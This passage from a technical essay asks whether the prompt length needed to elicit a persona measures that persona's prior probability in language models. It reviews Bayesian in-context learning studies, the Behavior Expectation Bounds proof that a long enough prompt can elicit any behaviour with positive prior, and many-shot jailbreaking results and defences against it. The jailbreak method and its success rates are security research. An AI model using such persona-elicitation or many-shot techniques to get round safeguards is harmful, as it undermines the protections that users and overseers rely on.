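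They acknowledge that small errors add up over long runs. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step will do so at least once in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. This matters less for N*, since the researcher supplies the examples and the model does not have to generate a long series. However, another violation, sensitivity to the order of the given examples, affects N* directly. It already appeared in GINC, where reordering four examples could change a transformer's accuracy by 10–40%.

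Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much these effects worsen prediction. They measure a model's extra surprisal compared with an ideal Bayesian forecaster. After 256 symbols from a random source with two possible symbols, the open model Qwen2.5-7B had 0.020 bits of extra surprisal on the next symbol, and the 14B version had 0.011 (a bit is 0.69 nats). With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. These results include a small correction that keeps every probability above zero. The 7B model was further from the ideal on a regression task, where it still had 0.131 bits of extra surprisal after 100 data points.

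Chlon and colleagues found that, on very short prompts, the Qwen models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies the models had seen. They used short prompts because the two converge as the prompt gets longer. A system that copied frequencies would give no probability to a symbol that had not yet appeared, but the Qwen models gave unseen symbols some probability.

They also traced the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer each token's position. Order had no measurable effect on small transformers they trained without this signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold and made predictions only slightly worse. Order effects of this kind look like noise that averages out over random orderings, so the definition of N* should include shuffling the examples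 as well as selecting them at random.

The small extra loss is less reassuring for rare personas, the ones that matter here, because a model could do this well on average and still underestimate their probability by a factor of a thousand. Suppose the correct posterior for a persona is 1 in 1,000 and a model gives it 1 in 1,000,000. Even if the next token always revealed which persona was speaking, this mistake would add only 0.0085 bits to the average loss, less than the 0.011 bits that Chlon and colleagues measured for the 14B model.

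### Coin flips, old evidence and sudden changes

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured models' priors separately from how the models updated on evidence. They asked open models with up to about 8 billion parameters to complete sentences about a coin flip, using 50 phrasings. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Base models generally kept giving heads a probability of 60–80% even when told how biased the coin was, while post-trained models responded somewhat better to the description. Showing the models actual flips worked much better than describing the bias. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although a gap remained after 100. This fits the earlier suggestion that examples are the more natural form of evidence for a base model.

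To study how the models update, they used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. An ordinary Bayesian count, which gives every flip equal weight, did not match the models' predictions. A count that shrank all earlier evidence by a constant factor at each new flip matched much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The best factor was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its post-trained version, so a flip lost half its weight after about five more flips in the base model and after about one in the post-trained model. Post-training also shortened the memory of Gemma 2 but lengthened that of Mistral.

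Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than poor updating. Giving less weight to older flips can also be rational. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would do the same, and in this experiment it did change. Speakers change in ordinary text too, so a model trained on dialogue and forum threads may be right to treat a recent sentence as better evidence of who is speaking now than an earlier one.

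The formula for N* also assumes that the model blends its hypotheses. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, argue that it may instead use only one. They showed GPT-3.5 sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, and asked whether the process behind them was random. For each of nine patterns, the model gave "random" a high probability until the sequence reached a certain length, then switched quickly to "non-random". When prompted to continue a sequence, a version of GPT-3.5 similarly went from random-looking flips to repeating the pattern. They interpret these jumps as model selection, in which only the most probable hypothesis determines the output, rather than the weighted average that Xie and colleagues describe.

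A fast switch is weaker evidence for selection than it may seem, because an averaging model can also switch quickly. A flip that fits a fixed pattern is twice as likely under the pattern as under a fair coin, so it adds 0.69 nats of evidence, and an averaging model would go from 10% to 90% in favour of the pattern in about six flips. If each example were only 1.2 times as likely under the pattern, the same shift would take about 24 examples, so weak evidence would be a better test of whether a model averages or selects.

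The distinction between averaging and selection can change N* a great deal. If a persona and its 999 rivals start out equally probable, and each example is 3 times as likely under the persona as under any rival, the persona needs 7 examples to outweigh the rivals combined under averaging, but only one under selection, where it just has to be more probable than each rival separately. Bigelow and colleagues also point out that averaging results over many trials can hide sudden changes. A smooth curve for p(N), the share of answers that fit the persona, could therefore come from many conversations that each switch abruptly at a different length.

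### Which prior the model uses

Even a model that updates correctly may start from a prior that doesn't match the frequencies in its training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on a limited set of tasks drawn from a larger family. In one setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of balls, and the model had to predict the next draw. A memorising strategy and a generalising strategy both apply Bayes' rule, but with different priors. The memorising prior covers only the urns in the training data, while the generalising prior covers the whole family.

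With few training urns, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they tended to generalise early in training and memorise later. The same pattern appeared when the tasks were linear regression and classification. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by applying Bayes' rule to training as well:

log-odds of memorising = c T^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

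where T is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The fitted constants are c, α and an exponent inside ΔK. Since α is positive, evidence for memorising grows more slowly than training time. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, and later the better fit can overcome it. With only these three constants, the theory predicted the transformers' outputs closely in every setting (for regression, R² averaged 0.97).

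Some earlier researchers had called the generalising solution non-Bayesian because it is not the best strategy for the tasks in the training set. But Wurgaft and colleagues argue that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if one allows for a preference for simple solutions and for slow accumulation of evidence. They tested settings in which two strategies explained almost all of the models' behaviour, and a large language model probably has many more strategies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

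For personas, π may therefore depend on how often each character appeared in the training data, how varied the characters were, and how long training lasted. GINC had only five concepts, so its networks were probably memorising, which would explain why they failed on new concepts. A model trained on millions of different writers might have a broad prior over possible people that gives some probability to a character it has never encountered. Prompt length would then be evidence about the model's prior but not about how common the character was in the data.

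The latest test, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), had models play 20 Questions and identify fictional proteins from simulated experiments, and compared the probabilities they stated with what Bayes' rule required. Models generally violated the rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models could calculate the correct posterior exactly, and with code they could approximate posteriors that have no exact solution. But working through Bayes' rule in writing is a different ability from weighting speakers correctly while predicting the next token. A reasoning model might also work out explicitly which character the examples describe, so N* could depend on whether the model reasons before it answers.

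### How much of the formula survives

Discounting makes the formula less accurate than any other departure from the ideal does. Suppose a model multiplies the evidence from all earlier examples by 0.88 whenever a new one arrives, as the base Llama did with coin flips, while the prior keeps its full weight. If each example is 3 times likelier under the persona, the accumulated evidence can never exceed 9.2 nats. A persona with a prior of 1 in 1,000 then needs 11 examples instead of 7 to become more likely than not, and one with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 never does, however long the prompt.

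In Gupta and colleagues' fits, however, the prior fades along with the old flips. If this also happened with personas, the two personas would take over after 5 and 8 examples, sooner than the formula predicts. Using the ordinary formula to calculate π from N* would make the rare persona look far too rare in the first case and too common in the second.

The order of the two personas is the same in both cases, as long as they have the same evidence rate and discount. A ranking by prompt length can therefore be correct even when the formula gives the wrong prior. One can also look for discounting in the measurements. With distinct examples in random order and a stable evidence rate, the persona's log-odds should rise linearly with the number of examples. If the line flattens, the model may be discounting old examples, or the examples may barely distinguish the persona from the remaining alternatives.

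## What can be proved about prompt length and prior mass

The formula for the takeover point assumes that each example supplies about the average amount of evidence. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proves that a prompt of a certain length is guaranteed to exist. The paper is about whether training can put a bad behaviour out of reach of every prompt, but the length in its theorem depends on the behaviour's prior mass, so the theorem is a natural place to look for a proof that length measures prior mass.

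### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. A scoring function gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as honesty. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. The framework then treats the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

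P = π P₋ + (1 − π) P₊.

Here P₋ represents the persona and P₊ represents all its alternatives, so the weight π is the persona's prior mass. Each component can combine many sources of text. The weights apply to whole texts, so conditioning on a prompt updates them by Bayes' rule, as in the log-odds formula.

The theorem requires the two components to be distinguishable. If we draw a text of any length from P₋ and then one more sentence, that sentence must on average favour P₋ over P₊ by more than κ nats, so κ is a lower bound on the evidence rate. The theorem also requires P₋ to stay bad after every possible prompt, meaning that its average score must be at most γ, a negative number.

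Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/κ) × (log 1/π + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The first term, divided by κ, is the takeover point for a small π. The other two cover the distance from even odds to near certainty, and come to 3.7 nats when ε is 0.1.

No positive π is small enough to make the behaviour unreachable, although a smaller one makes the guaranteed prompt longer.

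### Why the guarantee holds

In the proof, we draw a text s of k sentences from P₋. Each sentence adds more than κ nats on average to log [P₋(s)/P₊(s)], so the average of this log ratio is more than κk. Some text must reach at least the average, so we can choose as the prompt a text of k sentences that is more than e^(κk) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

Bayes' rule then limits how much weight P₊ can keep after the prompt. Scores run from −1 to +1, so shifting all the weight from one component to the other could change the average score by at most 2. The model's behaviour therefore differs from that of P₋ by at most

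2 × [(1 − π)/π] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)].

If k is large enough to make the last ratio smaller than πε/4, the difference is less than ε. Taking the logarithm of πε/4 gives the three terms of the theorem. The constant is slightly larger than necessary, since πε/2 would also work and would replace log 4 with log 2.

Most of this restates the log-odds formula. The proof adds that a suitable prompt exists. This is weaker than one might want, because N* averages over random selections of examples, and a random selection may do worse than the best one.

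Wolf and colleagues also prove a version for random prompts. It assumes that the evidence does not vary too much: over n sentences, the variance of the log ratio must stay below nσ². A text drawn from P₋ then works with probability at least 1 − δ if it is longer than both

(2/κ) × (log 1/π + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(κ²δ).

The part of the guaranteed length that depends on the prior has doubled, and the length now has a minimum that does not depend on the prior. With the values Wolf and colleagues estimated for one behaviour (κ = 20 and σ² = 50), this minimum is 5 sentences for a 90% chance of success. If the prior-dependent part is below the minimum for two personas, they have the same guaranteed length even if one has a far larger prior mass.

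### Prefixes, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often place an aligning text before the conversation. This prefix is evidence for P₊, which the prompt has to cancel before it can reduce the original deficit. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that each sentence of the prefix adds roughly κ′/κ sentences to the guaranteed length, where κ′ is the most evidence for P₊ that a prefix sentence supplies on average. The prefix also adds a smaller term that grows with the square root of its length, plus one sentence. With their estimates (κ′/κ = 1.5 and σ/κ = 0.35), a prefix of four sentences adds about nine sentences to a 90% guarantee.

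The model's own replies have the same effect in a conversation. If it begins by refusing, the refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. The user then has to write enough to offset every reply as well as the prior.

Another safeguard is to sample n responses and keep the best one. A bad response is then returned only if all n are bad, and the guaranteed length rises by (log n)/κ. Choosing among 100 responses adds 4.6 sentences if κ is 1, and about half a sentence if κ is 10.

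Measuring N* through a system prompt and several turns of conversation therefore adds an amount that depends on κ and κ′, which differ between personas. These additions could change the personas' ranking, which is a reason to keep the surrounding text short as well as fixed.

### A rarer persona can have a shorter guarantee

Suppose a persona has a prior mass of e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, and each of its sentences supplies 1 nat. With ε at 0.1, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of (10 + 3.7)/1 sentences is enough, which rounds up to 14. A second persona has a prior mass of e⁻³⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion, but each of its sentences supplies 10 nats, so its guaranteed length is (30 + 3.7)/10, which rounds up to 4. A ranking by guaranteed length would put the second persona first, although it is almost 500 million times rarer.

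Wolf and colleagues point out this possibility. The reversal, which we also saw with the librarian and the pirate, happens easily because the prior enters the formula only through its logarithm. Personas with priors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion have deficits from 6.9 to 20.7 nats, so at equal evidence rates the rarest needs only three times as much text as the most common. If evidence rates vary by more than a factor of three, they can reverse the order of any two personas in this range.

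### What the assumptions leave out

The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour that has "a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". Taken literally, this would include every behaviour of every language model, because the function that converts a network's output into probabilities never produces an exact zero. Which behaviours the result covers must therefore depend mostly on the two conditions on the components.

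To see why, suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence rude with probability 0.1. Rude sentences have positive probability and are easy to tell from polite ones, but no prompt makes the next sentence more likely to be rude. The theorem does not apply because no component with a fixed positive weight is always rude. A run of n rude sentences has probability 0.1ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. If every text stops at 20 sentences, an always-rude component does exist, with a weight of 10⁻²⁰, and each rude sentence gives about 2.3 nats of evidence for it. But it takes all 20 sentences to overcome the low prior weight, which leaves no sentence for the prompt to affect.

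Real models are less extreme, but many texts have more than one speaker. In a novel, a cruel character may say a few lines before a kind one replies. If P₋ can switch to a kind speaker in this way, it does not stay bad after every prompt. The condition that it must stay bad also excludes a character that behaves well until it gets an opportunity to behave badly, which is the kind of character the Waluigi argument is about.

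Wolf and colleagues draw some evidence for the mixture from Llama's internal activations. Given these activations, a simple classifier could tell desirable from undesirable statements with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 kinds of behaviour. So the model represents the difference between the two, but it could do this without predicting text as if one of two fixed speakers had written all of it.

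The assumption of a minimum evidence rate is easier to relax. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence can shrink as the prompt grows, as long as the total still increases without limit. The required length then no longer grows in proportion to log(1/π). If the nth sentence supplies 1/√n nats instead of 1, the persona with a prior of e⁻¹⁰ needs 57 sentences instead of 14, and the required length grows roughly with the square of the deficit.

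A further difficulty comes from how transformers process text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits on prompting without assuming a mixture. Suppose a prompt establishes a sailor, and the next ten pages are a recipe that a sailor and a librarian would copy out identically. In a fixed mixture, the sailor is exactly as probable after the recipe as before it, because the recipe favours neither speaker. In a transformer, by Yu and colleagues' analysis, the prompt's effect on the next token fades as more text follows it. The effect is roughly proportional to the prompt's length divided by a power of the later text's length.

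This result concerns very long texts. The length at which the effect becomes noticeable depends on the network and may exceed any practical context window. A model that keeps talking like a sailor would also keep adding evidence for the sailor persona. But the guarantee in Behavior Expectation Bounds covers only the next sentence, so it does not establish whether a persona lasts through a long answer.

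Yu and colleagues find a different problem when the prompt is much longer than the answer. The prompt can then outweigh the question so heavily that the model gives the same answer to any question with the same length and last token. A model that seems to have adopted a persona at such a prompt length might only be repeating itself, so a test would have to check that its answers still depend on the question.

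### The shortest prompt may be much shorter

The theorem puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt that works, but doesn't show how far below that limit the length could be. The proof uses a text that provides at least the average amount of evidence, and some texts provide far more.

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, found the best prompts for simple predictors by trying every prompt up to a given length. One predictor had learned from sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with either a 20% or a 70% chance of heads, and they wanted it to predict the 70% coin. The best prompt was always all heads, although such a sequence is not typical of either coin.

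One head favours the 70% coin over the 20% coin by log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25 nats, and one tail counts against it by 0.98 nats. Each flip of the 70% coin therefore supplies an average of 0.58 nats of evidence in its favour. If that coin started 10 nats behind, it would take about 18 typical flips to reach even odds, but only 8 heads in a row. The 70% coin produces 8 heads in a row only about 6% of the time.

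Wenliang and colleagues found a similar gap in a more complicated setting, where predictors learned from records of players of varying skill choosing between two slot machines. The best prompt for making a predictor play well showed a player who explored very little. It achieved the same winnings as a record of expert play with a quarter of the length. In these experiments, even a perfect Bayesian predictor responded better to an unusual text than to a faithful sample of the target behavior.

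For a persona, the equivalent of a run of heads is probably a caricature. A few lines of only the sailor's most distinctive expressions should bring out the persona in less text than a representative sample of the sailor's speech. The length of the shortest prompt therefore depends on both the persona's prior and how distinctive its most revealing lines are. N* partly avoids this by using random examples, though whoever writes them can still make them more or less of a caricature.

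Finding the shortest prompt is also hard in general. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a given length limit makes a given transformer perform a given task, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even when the task is a single question with one required answer. But the result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses specially built networks, so searches on ordinary models can still succeed.

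### Estimates from Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model from Meta. Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so they used the original chat model in place of P₊ and a copy fine-tuned on statements that express a negative trait, such as being disagreeable, in place of P₋.

To estimate κ, they sampled prompts of increasing length from the fine-tuned model, then sampled 64 continuations of 8 tokens for each prompt from the same model. They compared the log-probabilities that the two models assigned to these continuations. For agreeableness, the fine-tuned model's log-probability was higher by at least about 20 nats on average at every prompt length, which gives κ ≈ 20. For hostility to immigration, κ was about half as large.

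Another experiment to find the takeover point treated the chat model as the whole mixture. If that assumption holds, prompts drawn from P₋ should make the chat model more like P₋, with the difference between the two starting near log(1/π) and falling by κ with each sentence. For agreeableness, the difference fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences, and the fitted line reached zero at about three sentences.

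Wolf and colleagues also read and classified 32 responses after each sentence of ten prompts, and the model's behaviour changed at a similar length. An aligning prefix delayed the change by about one sentence.

These numbers are inconsistent as measurements of a single persona. Wolf and colleagues put log(1/π) between 18 and 30 nats for the behaviours they studied. If κ were 20, the line would reach zero after 0.9 to 1.5 sentences. For it to reach zero after 3 sentences, κ would have to be between 6 and 10.

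This is probably because the two experiments used different versions of P₋. For the estimate of 20, the fine-tuning statements were separated by a full stop and a line break. The chat model kept its original behaviour when prompted in this format, so it could stand for P₊. For the crossing at 3, the statements were separated by markers like those Llama uses between conversation turns, and the chat model's behaviour changed.

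The same chat model served as the well-behaved component in one experiment and as the whole mixture in the other, and whether prompts expressing the same trait worked depended partly on the separator. This is hard to reconcile with the trait having a single prior and a single evidence rate. At the very least, both quantities depend on the format as well as the trait.

The measurements also depend on the length of the continuations. Eight tokens are usually less than a sentence, so a full sentence would probably supply more than 20 nats. A starting difference of 18 nats shows only that π is at most e⁻¹⁸, about 1 in 66 million, and it could be much smaller. This is because, in a true mixture, the whole model gives every text at least π times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the log-probability under P₋ can exceed the log-probability under the whole model by at most log(1/π).

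Repeating the measurement with continuations of 20, 50 and 100 tokens would test the mixture assumption. Under that assumption, the starting difference should level off at log(1/π). If it kept growing, the fine-tuned model would not be a component of the chat model with any fixed weight.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the crossing experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B and estimated κ at 1 to 2, about a fifth of its value in the chat model. The base model began to write negative responses after a single sentence, and its behaviour changed more smoothly than the chat model's. They conjecture that post-training lowers a bad persona's prior but makes its text stronger evidence for that persona. This is plausible, because if an assistant almost never writes hostile sentences, a hostile sentence is a clearer sign that a different persona is writing. However, the base model's prompts used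 line breaks and the chat model's used turn markers, so some of the difference may come from the format.

If the conjecture is right, prompt length can fail to reflect most of what post-training does. For example, a persona might have a deficit of 5 nats and a κ of 1.5 in the base model, and a deficit of 25 nats and a κ of 7.5 after post-training. It would take over at the fourth sentence in both models, even though post-training had reduced its odds by a factor of almost 500 million.

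### A limit in the other direction

To infer from a short prompt that a persona was probable to begin with, we need a lower limit on the length of prompts that elicit it. Yu and colleagues derive such a limit by counting. There are fewer short prompts than long answers, so every model has some long answers that no short prompt can produce. Counting does not show which answers these are, and an enormous number of texts can express the same persona, so the argument gives no limit for a particular persona.

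Neither Yu and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues derive such a limit, but it follows from elementary probability. Imagine sampling a very large number of texts from a base model without a prompt. A fraction P(s) of them happen to begin with the exact words of some prompt s. Of these, a fraction q continue as the persona, where q is the posterior after reading s. These texts are only some of the ones in which the persona appears, so

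π ≥ P(s) × q.

At the takeover point, q is one half. Taking logarithms gives

surprisal of s ≥ log(1/π) − log 2.

A prompt that brings a persona to even odds must therefore be nearly as improbable as the persona itself, or more so. The inequality holds even if the model does not update like a Bayesian, provided that π includes every unprompted text in which the persona takes over at some point.

The limit can be informative for a short, natural prompt but is nearly worthless for a long one. If four words of one token each have a total surprisal of 12 nats and bring a persona to even odds, π is at least half of e⁻¹², or about 1 in 330,000. If a prompt of 300 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats is needed to reach even odds, the limit shows only that π is at least half of e⁻⁹⁰⁰.

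The inequality also explains the earlier finding that four well-chosen tokens can turn one of a model's least likely outputs into its most likely one. If each of the four tokens has a surprisal of 15 nats, the prompt has a total surprisal of 60 nats, which is compatible with an extremely small prior. A sentence of 20 ordinary tokens could have the same total. The two prompts are equally long in nats, which supports measuring prompt length by surprisal rather than by number of tokens.

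This check requires only one pass through a base model to compute the prompt's surprisal. It is less meaningful for a post-trained model, since post-training can also change how the model predicts a user's text.

One prompt usually gives a weak lower bound on π because its exact wording is improbable. Adding up P(s) × q over many prompts of the same length improves the bound, and in a fixed mixture the sum over all prompts of that length equals π. Searching for prompts that work does not help much, because it selects for high q and ignores P(s).

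*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, estimating how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive responses. The method draws prompts from a defined probability distribution, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, generates variations on these, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability of the extreme behaviour. For example, three rounds that each keep a tenth of the prompts would reach a 1 in 1,000 event. In some cases the method needed only 200 responses.

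The resulting probability depends on the chosen prompt distribution, which Eshra and colleagues build from a separate model's vocabulary. They warn against reading this probability as the frequency of the behaviour in ordinary use. Estimating π this way would require drawing prompts from the base model's own distribution and scoring how well the responses fit the persona.

### When length has to follow the prior

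Converting the limit on surprisal into a limit on length requires a cap on how much evidence one token can supply. Let D be the persona's initial deficit, log [(1 − π)/π]. If no token favours the persona by more than M nats, a prompt of L tokens supplies at most ML nats and cannot reach even odds unless L is at least D/M. The existence argument of Wolf and colleagues gives the other side, with κ now measured per token:

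D/M ≤ length of the shortest working prompt ≤ D/κ,

where one rounds the upper limit up to a whole token. For a deficit of 20 nats, a maximum of 5 nats per token and an average of 0.5, the shortest prompt has between 4 and about 40 tokens.

The range is just as wide when we infer the prior from the length. With the same M and κ, a shortest prompt of 20 tokens means the deficit is between about 9.5 and 100 nats. The persona's prior mass is then at most about 1 in 13,000 but could be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰.

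The maximum may also be larger than 5. If a persona uses a name once in every 10 tokens and its alternatives use it once in every 100,000, a single mention supplies 9.2 nats. A very short prompt can therefore elicit even a rare persona if it contains the name.

For two personas with these values of M and κ, the one with the lower prior is certain to need a longer prompt only if its deficit is more than about ten times the other's. A persona with a deficit of 2 nats has a prior of about 1 in 8. Another persona is certain to need a longer prompt than this one only if its prior is below about 1 in 500 million. Almost any pair a researcher would want to compare is closer together than this.

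Random examples allow a finer comparison, because the total evidence from many of them usually stays close to its average, which puts N* close to D/κ. Prompt length then puts two personas in the correct order whenever the ratio of their deficits is larger than the ratio of their rates.

If evidence rates differ by a factor of two, as they did for the two traits in the Llama experiments, a persona with a prior of 1 in 22,000 can require the same prompt length as one with a prior of about 1 in 500 million. Whether prompt length gives a usable ranking therefore depends on how much evidence rates vary between real personas, which has to be measured.

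## Many-shot jailbreaking: how behaviour changes with the number of examples

Much of the data on how models respond to long series of examples comes from security research. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly could make a post-trained model behave the same way. Prompts this long had only just become practical, because the largest context windows grew during 2023 from the length of a long essay to that of several novels. The paper's curves run from one example to more than two hundred, so they are a good test of whether behaviour changes with prompt length as the Bayesian formula predicts.

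### The original measurements

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all current at the time. The test questions included requests that break developers' usage policies, yes-or-no items about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and harmless questions that the model might answer with an insult. A classifier judged whether Claude 2.0 complied with the policy-breaking requests or refused them. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

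| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports that 5 examples have no effect on Claude 2.0 and 256 work consistently. "Consistently" is a little strong for these requests, since the attack's success rates at 205 examples still ranged from 39% to 73%. The rate of insults rose much sooner, passing 50% at about 8 examples, but took 256 to pass 90%. On the personality items, every model gave the malevolent answer almost every time after about 128 examples.

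If we define N* as the number of examples at which half the responses are harmful, then from the table N* is lowest for discrimination, at roughly 90, and next lowest for deception, at roughly 120. But deception had a higher rate of harmful responses than discrimination at 32, 64 and 205 examples. Because the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold as well as on the behaviours.

It's also doubtful that the four columns represent four personas. A single character, an assistant that never refuses, could give all four kinds of answer, and the differences would then reflect how firmly training discourages each kind. The personality items are better suited to ranking personas because they are about what the speaker is like.

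### A power law in the number of examples

Counting harmful responses says little about a behaviour that almost never occurs. Anil and colleagues therefore also took prewritten harmful answers and measured their surprisal after n examples, averaged over many questions. The results fit the formula

average surprisal = C n^(−s) + K.

K is the surprisal that remains however many examples the prompt contains, C is the surprisal above K with one example, and the exponent s sets how quickly this excess shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. If K is zero, a plot of log surprisal against log n is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −s.

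When the floor K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given surprisal is (C / target)^(1/s). Doubling C quadruples that number if s is 0.5 and multiplies it by about a thousand if s is 0.1. Raising the intercept C can greatly increase the number of examples needed to produce a behaviour, but only an exponent s of zero or a high K would prevent the behaviour at every prompt length.

The formula gives an infinite surprisal at zero examples, so it cannot describe the model's starting point. Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that replaces n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is another fitted constant. This version is finite at zero and was more accurate for short prompts on the psychopathy items, but they note that it may fit better only because it has an extra constant.

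Claude 2.0's base model showed the same kind of curve on six ordinary datasets, including trivia and common-sense questions. This suggests that a model learns bad behaviour from examples by the same mechanism as any other pattern. Other curves besides power laws also fit such data, and the main alternative is a Bayesian formula with an explicit prior.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same success rate. This may not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a single exponent fitted all sizes on two standard benchmarks, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, and only the floor changed with size. The same law did not fit the psychopathy items.

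The topic of the examples also mattered. Examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This makes sense if examples are evidence about a speaker, because someone who makes only discriminatory remarks may still be honest, while someone who breaks many different rules will probably break another.

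### What training changes

Anil and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly while a model went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. Both stages raised the intercept, so the bad answers became less probable without examples, but neither lowered the exponent. They then trained against the attack directly, using prompts with up to ten bad examples followed by a good response. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again, but the exponent was about the same.

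After enough supervised training, adding examples of good behaviour to the prompt stopped making good answers more probable. A Bayesian would expect this if the well-behaved persona already had nearly all the probability, because further evidence could barely raise it.

Training does not always leave the exponent unchanged. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations that mixed ordinary dialogue with good responses to series of bad examples. This flattened the slope on all four of their test sets and eliminated it on some. The tuned model still learned an unrelated number task from examples as well as before. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it covered a wider range of formats.

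The tests stopped at 48 examples because the context window held only 8,192 tokens. On one test set, the bad examples were projected to start working again at about 256, which would take roughly four times as much text as the window could hold. Training may therefore have postponed the change in behaviour rather than prevented it.

Training can change a persona's evidence rate as well as its prior if it can flatten the slope for one kind of behaviour without impairing other learning from examples.

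Text that opposes the examples can also have a much larger effect than its length would suggest. With 205 bad examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses 61% of the time. Putting 20 examples of refusals in front lowered this only to 54%, but a short warning before and after the examples lowered it to 2%. The refusals reduced the log-odds of a harmful response by about 0.3 nats, and the warning reduced them by about 4.3. The warning probably worked more as an instruction than as evidence about who was speaking.

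### Why the intercept is not a log prior

It is tempting to treat the intercept as a measure of log(1/π), since both describe where the model stands before the examples have had much effect. But the surprisal in the power law belongs to one exact answer, and a persona could have worded that answer in countless ways. Let q be the posterior. The model gives the answer at least q times the probability that the persona gives it, so

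surprisal of the answer ≤ log(1/q) + surprisal of the answer under the persona.

For a long answer, the second term is far larger than the first. Anil and colleagues measured surprisals from about 100 to 560 nats for free-text answers, and from about 10 down to 0.001 nats for yes-or-no items. A prior of one in a million contributes at most 13.8 nats. Adding a few sentences to the prewritten answers could therefore raise the intercept more than making the persona a million times rarer would.

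Ordinary helpful answers show the same thing. The Assistant persona has most of the probability in a post-trained model, so it starts with no deficit. Yet in the targeted-training experiments, good answers to harmless questions had surprisals of roughly 240 to 300 nats, about the same as harmful answers to harmful requests.

The intercept also changes for reasons that have little to do with personas. Changing how the prompt marked the two speakers shifted the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. Either the persona's prior depends on the format, as the Llama 2 experiments of Wolf and colleagues suggested, or the intercept measures something else. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also shifted the intercept.

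Changes in the intercept are more informative than its level, because the surprisal that comes from the answers' wording partly cancels when the same answers are used in both measurements. But reinforcement learning also raised the surprisal of good answers, probably because the model's own style had moved away from the style of the prewritten answers. Some of the rise in surprisal for harmful answers may have the same cause.

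Yes-or-no items largely avoid the problem of wording. A surprisal of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and 0.001 nats to 99.9%. But an ordinary assistant will sometimes give the same answer as the persona, so a low surprisal at the start does not necessarily mean the persona was probable.

### Slower than constant-rate updating

In the deception column of the table, the log-odds rise more slowly as examples are added, which suggests that later examples supplied less evidence than earlier ones. If the share of harmful responses is treated as the posterior, each additional example raised the log-odds by about 0.080 nats between 16 and 32 examples, 0.030 between 32 and 64, and 0.009 between 64 and 128. At the initial rate of 0.080, the model would have reached even odds at about 51 examples instead of roughly 120.

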